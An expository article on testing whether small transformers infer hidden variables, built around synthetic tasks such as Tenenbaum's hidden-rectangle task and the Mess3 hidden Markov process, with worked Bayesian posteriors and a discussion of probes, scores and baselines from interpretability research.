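# Synthetic tasks with a known hidden variable: testing whether transformers infer what generated a sequence

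## A hidden rectangle, and what an ideal observer would infer

A transformer is the type of neural network that underlies today's language models. It learns by predicting the next item in a sequence, which in a language model is a piece of text. It is hard to establish whether such a network infers anything about where its text came from, because nobody can write down the process that produced the text. Without that process, nobody can compute what an ideal observer would conclude from a given passage. In a synthetic task, researchers write a short program that generates sequences, hide one of its variables, and train a small transformer on the program's output. Since they know the program, they can calculate exactly what any part of a sequence reveals about the hidden variable, then compare the result with the network's predictions and with the numbers inside it.

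A latent variable is a quantity that shapes a sequence but never appears in it. In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on several processes with latent variables. They searched the networks' activations (the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output) for probability distributions over those variables. One of the processes draws points from an unseen rectangle and is simple enough to solve by hand.

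### The task

A square has grid lines at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7 along both axes. The left and right edges of a rectangle on this grid lie on two different lines out of eight, which can be chosen in 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 ways. The bottom and top edges can also be chosen in 28 ways, so the grid holds 28 × 28 = 784 rectangles. For each sequence, the program picks one of them at random, each with the same probability, and draws points inside it one after another. Each point is drawn uniformly, so any two regions of equal area inside the rectangle have the same chance of receiving it. The transformer receives the coordinates of the points but not the rectangle, and must predict each next point from the ones before it.

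The networks were tiny by current standards, with three layers and 128 numbers at each position. They trained on 20,000 sequences of 20 or 50 points, so each rectangle appeared about 25 times on average, with different points each time. A second version of the task spaces the grid lines unevenly, which changes only the lengths in the calculations below.

The rectangles come from psychology. Joshua Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning* (1998), wanted to explain how people learn a concept from a few positive examples without seeing a counterexample. Tenenbaum showed six people dots on a screen, told them the dots were random examples of healthy cholesterol and insulin levels, and asked them to use the mouse to mark the rectangle of healthy levels. The edges could fall anywhere. Restricting them to a grid leaves 784 possible rectangles, which a computer can go through one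 by one.

### The posterior and the size principle

An ideal observer knows everything about how the program works except which rectangle is hidden. Before seeing any points, the observer gives each rectangle a probability of 1/784. This is the prior, the probability of each value of the latent variable before any observations. After seeing some points, the observer has a posterior, the probability of each value given those points. The observer computes it with Bayes' rule, multiplying each rectangle's prior by the probability that the rectangle would have produced those points, then rescaling the results to sum to one.

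How probable are the points under a given rectangle h? If h has area A(h), a uniform draw has density 1/A(h) at every place inside it and zero outside. The draws are independent, so for n points the densities multiply:

p(points | h) = 1 / A(h)ⁿ if h contains every point, and 0 otherwise.

The prior is the same for all rectangles and cancels in the rescaling, which leaves

p(h | points) = A(h)⁻ⁿ / (sum of A(g)⁻ⁿ over every rectangle g that contains all the points).

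A single point outside a rectangle rules it out. Among rectangles that contain every point, smaller ones are more probable, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of points. Tenenbaum named this the size principle. Points drawn from a large rectangle usually spread across it, so it would be a coincidence if they all landed in one small part. If two rectangles start out equally probable and one has twice the area of the other, each point inside both halves the larger one's relative odds, and after ten such points the odds are 1,024 to 1 against it.

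The formula also splits into a horizontal part and a vertical part. Area is width times height, so A(h)⁻ⁿ is width⁻ⁿ times height⁻ⁿ. A rectangle contains all the points exactly when its horizontal interval covers all the x-coordinates and its vertical interval covers all the y-coordinates. The posterior over rectangles is therefore a posterior over 28 x-intervals multiplied by a posterior over 28 y-intervals, so 56 numbers are enough to reconstruct the table of 784. Even fewer would do, because the number of points and the four extreme coordinates determine the whole posterior. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) examines whether networks use this kind of split. A network that tracks several independent parts of a hidden process could keep one joint representation, whose dimension grows exponentially with the number of parts, or a separate representation for each part, in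 which case the dimensions add.

### Three points, worked through

Suppose the first three points are (2.3, 4.1), (3.6, 4.8) and (2.9, 5.5). The x-coordinates run from 2.3 to 3.6, so the left edge must be 0, 1 or 2 and the right edge 4, 5, 6 or 7, which gives 12 possible x-intervals. The y-coordinates run from 4.1 to 5.5, so the bottom edge must be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 and the top edge 6 or 7, which gives 10 possible y-intervals. Of the 784 rectangles, 12 × 10 = 120 contain all three points.

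With n = 3, each interval gets a weight of one over its length cubed. Sorting the surviving intervals by length gives this table:

| Length | Surviving x-intervals | Surviving y-intervals | Weight of each (1/length³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.12500 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.03704 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.01563 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.00800 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.00463 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.00292 |
| Sum of weights | 0.2821 | 0.2585 | |

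The shortest x-interval, from 2 to 4, has posterior 0.125 / 0.2821 = 0.443. The shortest y-interval, from 4 to 6, has posterior 0.125 / 0.2585 = 0.484. The smallest rectangle still possible combines these two intervals, so its posterior is the product of theirs, about 0.21.

That makes it by far the most probable rectangle, though it is still probably not the true one. Four other rectangles extend it by one unit on one side. Each has (2/3)³ = 0.30 times its probability, or about 0.063, so the four together have a probability of 0.25, compared with its 0.21. The full 7 × 7 square is still possible, with a probability of roughly 1 in 8,600.

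The observer's real job is to predict the next point, and for that the right tool is the posterior predictive: the distribution of the next observation, averaged over the posterior. What is the chance that the fourth point falls inside 2–4 × 4–6? Every surviving rectangle contains that region, whose area is 4, so under a rectangle h the chance is 4/A(h). The average over the posterior splits by axis again. Along x it is the average of 2/width:

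2 × (sum of 1/width⁴) / (sum of 1/width³) = 2 × 0.10567 / 0.28212 = 0.749.

The same calculation along y gives 2 × 0.10016 / 0.25850 = 0.775. The product is 0.58, whereas an observer who was certain of the smallest rectangle would answer 1.

The remaining 0.42 of the probability lies mostly close by. Along the x-axis, the chances that the next point lands in each unit-wide strip, from 0–1 to 6–7, are about 0.02, 0.09, 0.37, 0.37, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.01. The predicted probability is high and flat where the data are and falls gradually on both sides, even though every candidate rectangle has sharp edges.

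The shoulders shrink quickly as points accumulate. If seventeen more points arrive without changing the extreme coordinates, the same 120 rectangles remain possible, but each interval's weight is now one over its length to the twentieth power. On the x-axis, each of the two intervals of length 3 has (2/3)²⁰ = 0.0003 times the weight of the shortest, and the longer ones have almost none, so the shortest has posterior probability 1/1.0006. The y-axis gives nearly the same figure, so the smallest rectangle has posterior probability 0.999. The next table shows the full progression.

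| Points seen | Rectangles left | Smallest one left | Its posterior | Chance that the next point falls inside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 2–3 × 4–5 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 180 | 2–4 × 4–5 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 120 | 2–4 × 4–6 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 120 | 2–4 × 4–6 | 0.999 | 0.9996 |

After 20 points, an observer who always picks the smallest surviving rectangle gives almost the same prediction as the ideal observer (1 against 0.9996), but after three points their predictions differ widely (1 against 0.58). This is one reason to compare a network with the ideal observer at every position in the sequence.

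### Observers who are less than ideal

Tenenbaum compared the ideal observer with two simpler ones. The first, MIN, always takes the smallest rectangle that contains the examples. The second, weak Bayes, rules out rectangles that don't contain all the examples but ignores the size principle, so the remaining rectangles keep their prior odds.

In the worked example, the three give very different answers to whether the place (5.5, 5) belongs to the hidden rectangle. MIN excludes it. Weak Bayes gives a probability of 0.5, because half of the surviving x-intervals reach that far. The ideal observer gives 0.16. After twenty points with the same extremes, the ideal observer's probability drops to about one in a million, while weak Bayes still gives 0.5.

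Tenenbaum's version, where edges can fall at any real number, has a formula for this sharpening. If r is the range of n examples along one axis, and the prior favours no particular scale, the chance that the concept extends at least a distance d past the outermost example on one side is (1 + d/r)⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾. When d = r, this chance is 1/4 after three examples and 1/512 after ten.

People behaved much more like the ideal observer than like either rival. Each of the six subjects completed 216 trials, in which Tenenbaum varied the number of dots from 2 to 50 and their spread along both axes. The subjects drew their rectangles further past the dots when the dots were widely spread, and less far when there were many of them. The Bayesian model reproduced both trends, whereas MIN predicts no extension and weak Bayes predicts a constant one. The Bayesian model fitted the averages closely when Tenenbaum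 gave it a prior with a typical rectangle size of 5 units in a 24-unit-wide window, but with the scale-free prior it missed part of the pattern for small numbers of dots.

A transformer that tracked only which rectangles remain possible would resemble weak Bayes, and its predictions would stay too broad late in a sequence. One that committed to a single best guess would resemble MIN, since with a uniform prior the most probable rectangle is always the smallest one still possible. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, raise this second possibility for language models. They contrast model averaging, in which every hypothesis contributes in proportion to its posterior probability, with model selection, in which only the most probable hypothesis determines the prediction. As evidence accumulates, predictions change smoothly under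 averaging but jump under selection when a different hypothesis becomes the most probable.

### Why training favours the posterior predictive

The transformer's training includes none of this arithmetic. The network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, start out random. At each position, the network outputs a probability distribution q for the next item, or token, and receives a penalty of −log q(y), where y is the token that came next. The penalty is small for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average penalty, called the cross-entropy loss.

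Points in a plane don't come from a finite list of tokens, so the transformer's output has to be adapted. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) divides the range of possible values into bins and has the network output a probability for each bin, as in a histogram. On the rectangle grid, using one bin per unit square would lose no information, because every candidate edge lies on a grid line and so the ideal predicted density is constant within each of the 49 squares.

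The loss has a definite best answer. Write c for the points seen so far, p(y | c) for the posterior predictive and q(y | c) for the network's prediction. Now fix c and consider all the sequences the program could produce that begin with it. The rectangles behind those sequences occur in proportion to their posterior, so the next point follows p(y | c). The average penalty after c is therefore

−Σ p(y | c) log q(y | c) = −Σ p(y | c) log p(y | c) + Σ p(y | c) log( p(y | c) / q(y | c) ),

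where the sums run over the possible values of y (for a continuous y, integrals replace them). The first term on the right is the entropy of the ideal prediction. It measures how unpredictable the next point is even for the ideal observer, and the network has no influence on it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q, and it is never negative. To see this, use the fact that log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q/p gives

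Σ p log(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p ≤ 0,

and flipping the sign turns this into the claim. The divergence is zero only when q equals p everywhere. So the average penalty after c is lowest when the network outputs exactly the posterior predictive, and since this holds for each c separately, it holds for the loss as a whole.

Müller and colleagues derive the same identity, that the loss equals the average divergence from the ideal prediction plus a constant. They conclude that the difference between two networks' losses measures how much closer one is to the ideal, even on tasks where nobody can compute the ideal prediction.

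The third point of the worked example shows how large the penalty for premature certainty can be. After two points, the smallest surviving rectangle was 2–4 × 4–5, and the third point, (2.9, 5.5), fell outside it. An observer who had settled on that rectangle would have given the point a density of zero and received an infinite penalty. The ideal observer gave it a density of 0.038 per unit of area, for a penalty of 3.26 (with natural logarithms). An observer who had learned nothing and spread the probability evenly over the whole 7 × 7 square would have received a penalty of 3.89.

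Some experiments with continuous data penalise the squared distance between a single predicted value and the true one. With this loss, the best prediction is only the mean of the posterior predictive, which is (3.06, 4.81) after the three example points. A network could output the correct mean at every position without representing how uncertain the prediction is.

### What the proof leaves open

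The proof describes the best possible predictor and applies to any model that outputs probabilities, not just transformers. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) give a version of it in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* and add that it does not settle whether a particular architecture can represent or learn the optimal function. A network may be too small to express the function, or training may stall before finding it. The proof also averages over everything the program could generate, whereas a real training set is finite. A network that memorised 20,000 training sequences would have a very low loss on them but might do badly on a new one.

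The loss constrains predictions only after contexts that the program can produce. No rectangle on the grid yields a point at (9, 9), so two networks could both reach the minimum loss exactly and still make completely different predictions after seeing that point.

Suppose a network's predictions match the posterior predictive at every position. Its weights do not change while it processes a sequence, so any information it has about that sequence's rectangle must come from the points it has seen so far. This is called in-context inference. The match alone does not show how the network computes its predictions, because different methods could produce the same ones. The network might represent something like the 784 probabilities and average over them, or it might track a few extreme coordinates and convert those directly into a prediction. Agarwal and colleagues therefore describe their result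 as one about the function a transformer computes from input to output.

To learn more, researchers have to examine the network's internal computation. At every position in the sequence, a transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the current point. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back, and after the last layer a final map turns the vector into the prediction. Attention moves information between positions. At each position, the network assigns weights that sum to one to the current and earlier positions, then adds in a weighted average of vectors computed from the residual streams there. This is how the vector at the third point can contain information about the first two. If almost all the weight went to the point furthest to the right, for instance, the average would contain the largest x-coordinate so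 far.

Researchers usually read the residual stream with a linear probe, a linear map fitted to predict a chosen quantity from the activations. For the rectangle task, a researcher runs the trained network on many new sequences, records the 128 activations at the last point of each, and computes the exact posterior for each sequence. The researcher then fits a map from the 128 activations to the 784 posterior probabilities, with a final step that makes the outputs positive and sum to one, and tests it on sequences not used in the fitting. Zhang and colleagues used probes this way, and *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, by Shai, Teixeira and colleagues, did so for processes whose hidden state changes during the sequence.

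A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the network uses it to make its prediction. Testing that requires an intervention, in which the researcher edits the activations in mid-computation and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. In the worked example, suppose some direction in the residual stream appears to encode the largest x-coordinate so far, and a researcher shifts the activations along it as though that coordinate were 4.6 instead of 3.6. For the ideal observer, this change rules out a right edge at 4 and raises the chance that the next point has an x-coordinate between 4 and 5 from 0.10 to 0.26. If the network uses that direction as the ideal observer uses the coordinate, its prediction should change by the same amount.

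## How to design a task whose posterior can be computed exactly

The posterior in the rectangle task is easy to compute because the hidden rectangle stays the same throughout a sequence and the points are independent of one another given the rectangle. Other tasks lack one or both of these features, so their posteriors have to be computed differently.

### A latent variable that stays fixed

If the latent variable has a short list of possible values, a computer can go through all of them, as it does with the 784 rectangles. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) does this for lists of regression weights and lists of Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. To score a candidate chain, the computer multiplies the probabilities the chain gives to the transitions seen so far. After one symbol, the posterior still equals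 the prior because there has been no transition yet.

Some lists of hypotheses are too long to enumerate but symmetric enough that a formula gives the exact posterior. Agarwal and colleagues hid a bijection, a one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, and showed the network one pair at a time. When the k-th input appears, the earlier pairs have taken k − 1 outputs, and the remaining 21 − k are equally probable. The entropy of the ideal prediction is therefore log₂(21 − k) bits, which falls from 4.32 bits for the first input to 1 bit for the nineteenth.

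A latent variable can also be continuous. Its posterior can still be computed exactly if the prior is conjugate to the likelihood, meaning that the posterior has the same form as the prior, with updated parameters. Zhang and colleagues used a biased coin whose chance θ of giving a 1 comes from a Beta(2, 8) distribution, with density proportional to θ(1 − θ)⁷. Each 1 multiplies the density by θ and each 0 multiplies it by 1 − θ, so after h ones and t zeros the posterior is Beta(2 + h, 8 + t). The chance that the next toss gives a 1 is (2 + h)/(10 + h + t). After six ones in ten tosses, this is 8/20 = 0.4, halfway between the prior mean of 0.2 and the observed frequency of 0.6.

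The counts h and t are a sufficient statistic, meaning they keep all the information in the observations about the latent variable. They are enough to make the best possible prediction, as are the number of points and the extreme coordinates in the rectangle task.

The designer also has to decide which prior counts as correct. Suppose the training data contained only two coins, with θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.3. After the same ten tosses, an observer who knows these two values is almost sure the coin is the second one and predicts a 1 with probability 0.30, not 0.40. Both are exact posterior predictives, 0.30 under the prior over the two training coins and 0.40 under the wider distribution they came from. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) compares trained networks with both kinds of predictive in tasks with hidden urns, regression weights and Markov chains. It varies the task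 diversity, which is the number of distinct latent values in the training data.

### A hidden state that changes

In a hidden Markov model, an unseen state changes at random from step to step and determines the probability of each visible symbol. The posterior over the current state is called the belief state. It is a sufficient statistic for prediction because two histories that lead to the same belief state have the same distribution over everything that follows.

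Shai and colleagues trained one of their transformers on Mess3, a process with three states and three symbols, both labelled A, B and C here. At each step the state stays the same with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The new state then emits its matching symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the other symbols with probability 0.075.

A sequence of n symbols has 3ⁿ possible hidden paths behind it, but an observer does not need to list them. The forward algorithm keeps one number per state and updates these numbers after each symbol x:

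new belief in s ∝ P(x | s) × Σ P(r → s) × (old belief in r),

where the sum runs over all states r, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. The inner sum accounts for a possible change of state, and the factor in front of it is Bayes' rule applied to the new symbol.

The belief starts at 1/3 in each state. The possible switch leaves this unchanged, because the switching probabilities are the same for all three states. If the first symbol is A, the weights are 0.85/3, 0.075/3 and 0.075/3, which rescale to 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If the second symbol is B, the chance that the new state is A, before accounting for the B, is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.075 + 0.05 × 0.075 = 0.7725. The rest of the update goes as follows.

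| | State A | State B | State C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after symbol A | 0.8500 | 0.0750 | 0.0750 | 1 |
| After a possible switch | 0.7725 | 0.1138 | 0.1138 | 1 |
| Chance that the state emits B | 0.0750 | 0.8500 | 0.0750 | |
| Product of the two rows above | 0.0579 | 0.0967 | 0.0085 | 0.1632 |
| Belief after symbols A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 | 1 |

The sum of the products, 0.1632, is the probability the observer gave symbol B before seeing it. Unlike in the rectangle task, the order of the symbols matters here. If B comes first and A second, the beliefs in A and B swap.

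To predict the next symbol, the observer applies the possible switch again and then the emission probabilities. If b is the belief in one state, the next state is that one with probability 0.05 + 0.85b, and the matching symbol appears with probability

0.075 + 0.775 × (0.05 + 0.85b) = 0.11375 + 0.65875b.

After A and B, the three symbols therefore have probabilities of 0.348, 0.504 and 0.148.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) treats Mess3 as a family with two adjustable numbers: α, the chance that a state emits its matching symbol, and x, the chance of switching to each of the other states. A higher α makes each symbol more informative, and a higher x makes old evidence lose relevance faster. Without new symbols, the belief's distance from 1/3 is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step. This factor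 is 0.85 in the version above, so the distance halves in a little over four steps. In another version, with x = 0.15, the factor is 0.55.

### Linear regression

Here the latent variable is a vector of weights w. The network sees pairs of an input x and an output y = w·x + noise, and must predict y for a new input. If the weights have independent standard normal priors and the noise is normal with variance σ², the posterior over w is also normal. With the inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the outputs in a vector y, it has

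covariance S = (I + XᵀX/σ²)⁻¹ and mean m = S Xᵀy/σ².

The prediction for a new input x is normal, with mean m·x and variance xᵀSx + σ². Suppose there is one weight, the noise variance is 0.25, and the only example so far is x = 1, y = 1. Then S = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 and m = 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. At x = 1 the prediction has mean 0.8 and variance 0.45, and at x = 2 it has mean 1.6 and variance 1.05. The observer is less certain when x is further from zero because any error in the weight is multiplied by x.

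Agarwal and colleagues used three weights, the same noise variance and six example pairs, and trained the network to classify the output into one of 41 bins. Scoring only the mean would be a weaker test, because ridge regression, a standard method that involves no posterior, also gives m.

### Paths that must end somewhere

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) uses random walks on a square lattice. A walker starts at the origin, takes 20 steps left, right, up or down, and must finish at a set endpoint, sometimes while avoiding obstacles. All paths that satisfy the conditions are equally probable, so computing exact probabilities only requires counting them.

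Let H(τ, z) be the number of valid paths of τ steps from position z to the endpoint. With no steps left, H is 1 at the endpoint and 0 everywhere else. For τ ≥ 1, H(τ, z) is 0 if z is an obstacle, and otherwise the sum of H(τ − 1, z′) over the four neighbours z′ of z. Dynamic programming computes the counts for τ = 1, then τ = 2 and so on, using the counts for each τ to calculate the next. With τ steps left, the chance of stepping from z to z′ is H(τ − 1, z′)/H(τ, z).

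In one variant, the endpoint is hidden and is equally likely to be (4, 0) or (−4, 0). Suppose the walker is at (2, 0) after eight steps, with twelve steps left. From there, 792² = 627,264 paths lead to (4, 0) and 220² = 48,400 lead to (−4, 0). Since the origin is equally far from both endpoints, the posterior odds equal the ratio of these counts, and (4, 0) has probability 0.93.

### Ruling out shortcuts

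A task with an exact posterior is informative only if a network must infer the hidden variable to score well. The bijection task keeps a network from relying on memorized pairings, because there are 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) possible pairings and Agarwal and colleagues drew new ones for every training batch. In another of their tasks, each sequence comes from its own randomly drawn hidden Markov model, whose probabilities are given in a header at the start. To predict well, the network has to carry out the forward algorithm for a process it has not encountered before.

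The rectangle task is weaker in this respect, since its 784 rectangles recur throughout training. Mess3 is weaker still, because its probabilities never change. Shai and colleagues' network had a context of ten symbols, so there were only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences, and training drew at least 64 million samples. In principle, a large enough lookup table could have predicted just as well.

Testing on latent values that the training data left out is a more direct check of generalisation. Zhang and colleagues shifted the whole prior, for example by drawing test coins from Beta(8, 2) instead of Beta(2, 8). The grid-walker experiments omitted this check in order to measure the loss precisely, over every possible sequence of up to eight moves, with each sequence weighted by its exact probability. The paper acknowledges that this does not measure generalisation.

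The sequences must also be short enough for uncertainty to remain. Zhang and colleagues used sequences of 500 coin tosses, but their prior has only as much weight as ten tosses. If 400 of the 500 tosses gave a 1, an ideal observer with the training prior would predict 0.788 and an observer who simply counted would predict 0.8, so predictions at the final position hardly distinguish the two.

Their rectangle results have a similar weakness because they probed the network only at the last point of each sequence. On the evenly spaced grid, the smallest surviving rectangle has a posterior of at least 0.90 after 20 points, wherever the points fall.

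After enough tokens in one state, the posterior puts nearly all its weight on that state, and a network can recognise the state without knowing the dynamics. This can inflate probe scores. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a student network on text with a hidden eight-state process, and compared it with a control network that had seen the eight states just as often but had not learned how each state constrains the next. A probe of the control still explained 41% of the variance in the ideal observer's beliefs, only about eight percentage points less than a probe of the student. Sequences can also be too short. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found that beliefs varied too little over sequences of four symbols for the usual trend in probe scores to hold.

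Finally, some distinct latent states should share a next-token distribution. Mess3 has no such states, because the formula 0.11375 + 0.65875b can be inverted. The correct output probabilities therefore determine the belief state, and a network that predicts Mess3 perfectly must encode that state in its output, however it computes its predictions.

RRXOR, another process from Shai and colleagues, separates the posterior from the next-token prediction. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, and repeats. For an observer who knows where each group of three begins, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the third bit depends on the first. So if a network's activations after the first bit distinguish 0 from 1, the prediction of the second bit cannot be the reason. One of the grid walks has the same property.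 At (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), its obstacles allow only moves up or down, with equal odds, but the probabilities of later moves differ among the three positions.

### Scores

Researchers can score a network's predictions or the quantities a probe reads from its activations. For predictions, the most complete score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the exact distribution to the network's, which equals the network's excess loss. A simpler score is the entropy error, the absolute difference between the two distributions' entropies. The simplest is whether both distributions have the same most probable symbol.

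These scores can disagree. As an example, we can compare three observers of the same Mess3 sequence A, B: the ideal observer, one who uses only the last symbol, and one who remembers both symbols but in the wrong order.

| Observer | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | KL divergence (nats) | Entropy error (bits) | Top guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.348 | 0.504 | 0.148 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Last symbol only | 0.163 | 0.674 | 0.163 | 0.103 | 0.199 | B |
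| Wrong order | 0.504 | 0.348 | 0.148 | 0.058 | 0 | A |

The observer who ignores the first symbol makes the correct top guess but has the largest divergence. The observer with the wrong order has no entropy error, because rearranging the three probabilities doesn't change their entropy. Agarwal and colleagues used entropy error as their main score, but also checked the KL divergence because entropy error misses this kind of mistake.

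KL divergence can also miss errors. Researchers usually average it over many contexts, so a large error in a rare context barely changes the result. It also measures only the next-token prediction. In RRXOR, a network that had lost track of the first bit would have zero divergence when predicting the second, and the error would appear one step later. Papers also differ in which distribution they put first and whether they use nats or bits (one nat is 1.44 bits), so their figures are not always comparable.

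The usual score for a probe is R², the share of the target's variance that the probe explains. A probe that always outputs the average belief scores zero, and a perfect probe scores one. R² also depends on how the sequences are weighted. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) fits its Mess3 probes on all 9,840 sequences of one to eight symbols and weights each by its probability, so more common sequences affect the fit more.

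A high R² also doesn't show what else the activations contain. The grid-walker paper therefore fits one map from the activations to the target, to measure how well they predict it, and another from the target to the activations, to measure how much of their variation it explains. If three numbers explain most of the variation in 64 or more dimensions, they are a large part of what the layer represents.

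The accuracy of a probe's top guess is the easiest score to understand, but it is a poor measure of uncertainty. On the evenly spaced grid, Zhang and colleagues' probe picked the right rectangle 87.3% of the time after 20 points and 99.5% after 50. The posterior is nearly certain by then, so these figures mostly show that the network had identified the rectangle. They are weaker evidence of whether it had represented how likely the alternatives were.

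### Baselines

An untrained network provides one baseline for judging whether a probe score is evidence of learning. Its random weights still mix the input symbols into the activations, and a linear map may be able to extract the belief from that mixture. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) trained 15 transformers on hidden Markov models at three levels of difficulty, and its probes recovered the exact beliefs with an R² of 0.925, 0.849 and 0.777. Trained networks had no reliable advantage over untrained ones. A baseline that used only the last four symbols matched or beat the trained activations on the KL divergence of the recovered beliefs. In a process where old evidence fades, a few recent symbols contain most of the information about the hidden state.

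Shai and colleagues used a related control and got a more favourable result, in that the probe's error on Mess3 fell during training. A high R² alone does not establish that a network learned to track beliefs. The evidence is how far the score rises above the same network's score before training.

Another control shuffles the beliefs among the sequences before fitting the probe. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* uses it to check that the probe cannot fit arbitrary targets. An untrained network can pass this test because its activations depend on the input, so shuffling cannot replace the comparison with an untrained network.

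Researchers can also probe for other quantities that seem equally hard to compute. In a hidden Markov model with four states and 64 symbols, Zhang and colleagues probed for the ideal observer's forecast of the next state and for the next state in the most likely path, which the Viterbi algorithm finds. From the same activations, the probe's accuracy was 90.8% for the forecast and 59.8% for the path. This comparison favors the forecast, because the path also depends on a symbol that the network had not yet received. When the activations included that symbol, the gap was much smaller, with accuracy of 86.5% for the updated posterior and 80.8% for the path.

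The same team tested whether the network stored its input. In sequences drawn from a normal distribution, a probe at the tenth position recovered the tenth value almost perfectly but the first nine only roughly, even though the mean and spread of all ten were easy to read. This suggests that the network kept a summary of the sequence rather than a copy.

Training other architectures shows whether a result depends on using a transformer. Agarwal and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence through a running memory, and plain feedforward networks, which have no attention or memory. A recurrent network did about as well as the transformer on bijections but much worse on hidden Markov models, so only the second task distinguishes the two architectures. The grid-walker study trained 60 recurrent networks to see whether equally good predictors organise their activations alike.

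### What an exact posterior buys, and what it costs

With an exact posterior, an interpretability researcher can calculate what a network's activations should contain for every sequence before examining them. The researcher can also measure how far the network's predictions fall short of the best possible ones, which nobody can do for ordinary text. For the networks in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, this excess loss was about 0.02 nats per token.

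An exact posterior also lets researchers calculate the correct output after an intervention, which is why *Pretty Linear Liars* uses Mess3. For example, if researchers swap the encoded beliefs in A and B after the sequence A, B, the predicted probabilities of those two symbols should swap exactly. Without an exact posterior, they could check only whether the output moved in roughly the right direction.

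Computing the posterior exactly limits how complex a task can be, and even small changes can make the posterior too hard to compute. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) give an example in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*. In their task, each new symbol depends on one of the previous m symbols, and the latent variable is the set of probabilities for choosing each position. The prior would be conjugate if the observer could see which position the program chose at each step. Because that choice is hidden, the posterior has no closed form, so they use approximations.

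*Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?* (Reuter, Rudner and colleagues, 2025) uses richer statistical models and compares its network's output with samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard method for approximating posteriors. When the two disagree, the error could be in either one.

Tasks whose posterior can be computed exactly are also small. Shai and colleagues' processes had three to five states and two or three symbols, whereas modern language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues list their simple likelihoods as a limitation and suggest extending the work to hierarchical models, in which one latent variable governs others.

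The hardest limitation to remove is that the designer knows the answer in advance. A probe can find only a quantity that somebody thought to compute. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models generate the same sequences with the same probabilities, so the designer's description of the process is not the only possible one. For example, a designer could split state A of Mess3 into two copies that behave identically. The belief state would then have four numbers instead of three, but no amount of training data would let a network tell the copies apart.

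## The view that transformers encode the posterior

The designer of a synthetic task computes the posterior at every position in a sequence. On one view, a trained transformer does much the same. At each position it stores a probability distribution over the latent variable, updates it when a new symbol arrives, and uses the result to make its prediction. The case for this view consists of a short statistical argument and several experiments, which differ considerably in what they can show.

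### From good predictions to the posterior

Zhang and colleagues start from the fact that a network's prediction depends on the sequence only through the network's activations. Call the activation vector at position n the embedding, φ. The network computes φ from the observations x₁, …, xₙ, and its last layers turn φ into a distribution for the next observation. Suppose this distribution always equals the posterior predictive. Two sequences that call for different predictions must then have different embeddings, because otherwise the last layers would give both the same output. In symbols,

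p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) = p(xₙ₊₁ | φ).

Statisticians call such a φ a predictive sufficient statistic. Nothing else in the sequence would improve the next prediction.

The posterior has this property too. If the observations are independent given a latent variable h, then

p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ p(xₙ₊₁ | h) p(h | x₁, …, xₙ),

where the sum runs over all values of h. The sequence appears only in the last factor, which is the posterior. The same formula holds for a hidden Markov model if h stands for the state at the next step. The calculation is also easy, since it is a weighted sum of fixed distributions, and Zhang and colleagues expect that a single layer could approximate it. A network that stored the posterior would have little work left to do.

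The connection is tighter for exchangeable sequences, such as coin tosses or points in a rectangle, whose probability does not change when they are reordered. Here Zhang and colleagues rely on a theorem from Bernardo and Smith's textbook *Bayesian Theory*: a statistic sufficient for prediction is also sufficient for the latent variable. The embedding of a perfect predictor therefore determines the posterior.

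However, an embedding can determine the posterior without representing it explicitly. In the coin task, the ideal probability of a 1 after h ones in n tosses is (2 + h)/(10 + n). Since n is known at any given position, this number determines h and therefore the whole posterior. A network whose embedding held only its next prediction would thus satisfy the theorem. In the rectangle task, so would a network that stored only the four extreme coordinates, or even an unprocessed list of the points. The argument concerns only which information the embedding contains, not how it is encoded. It also assumes perfect predictions. A network whose predictions are slightly worse than optimal could lack any information that rarely affects them.

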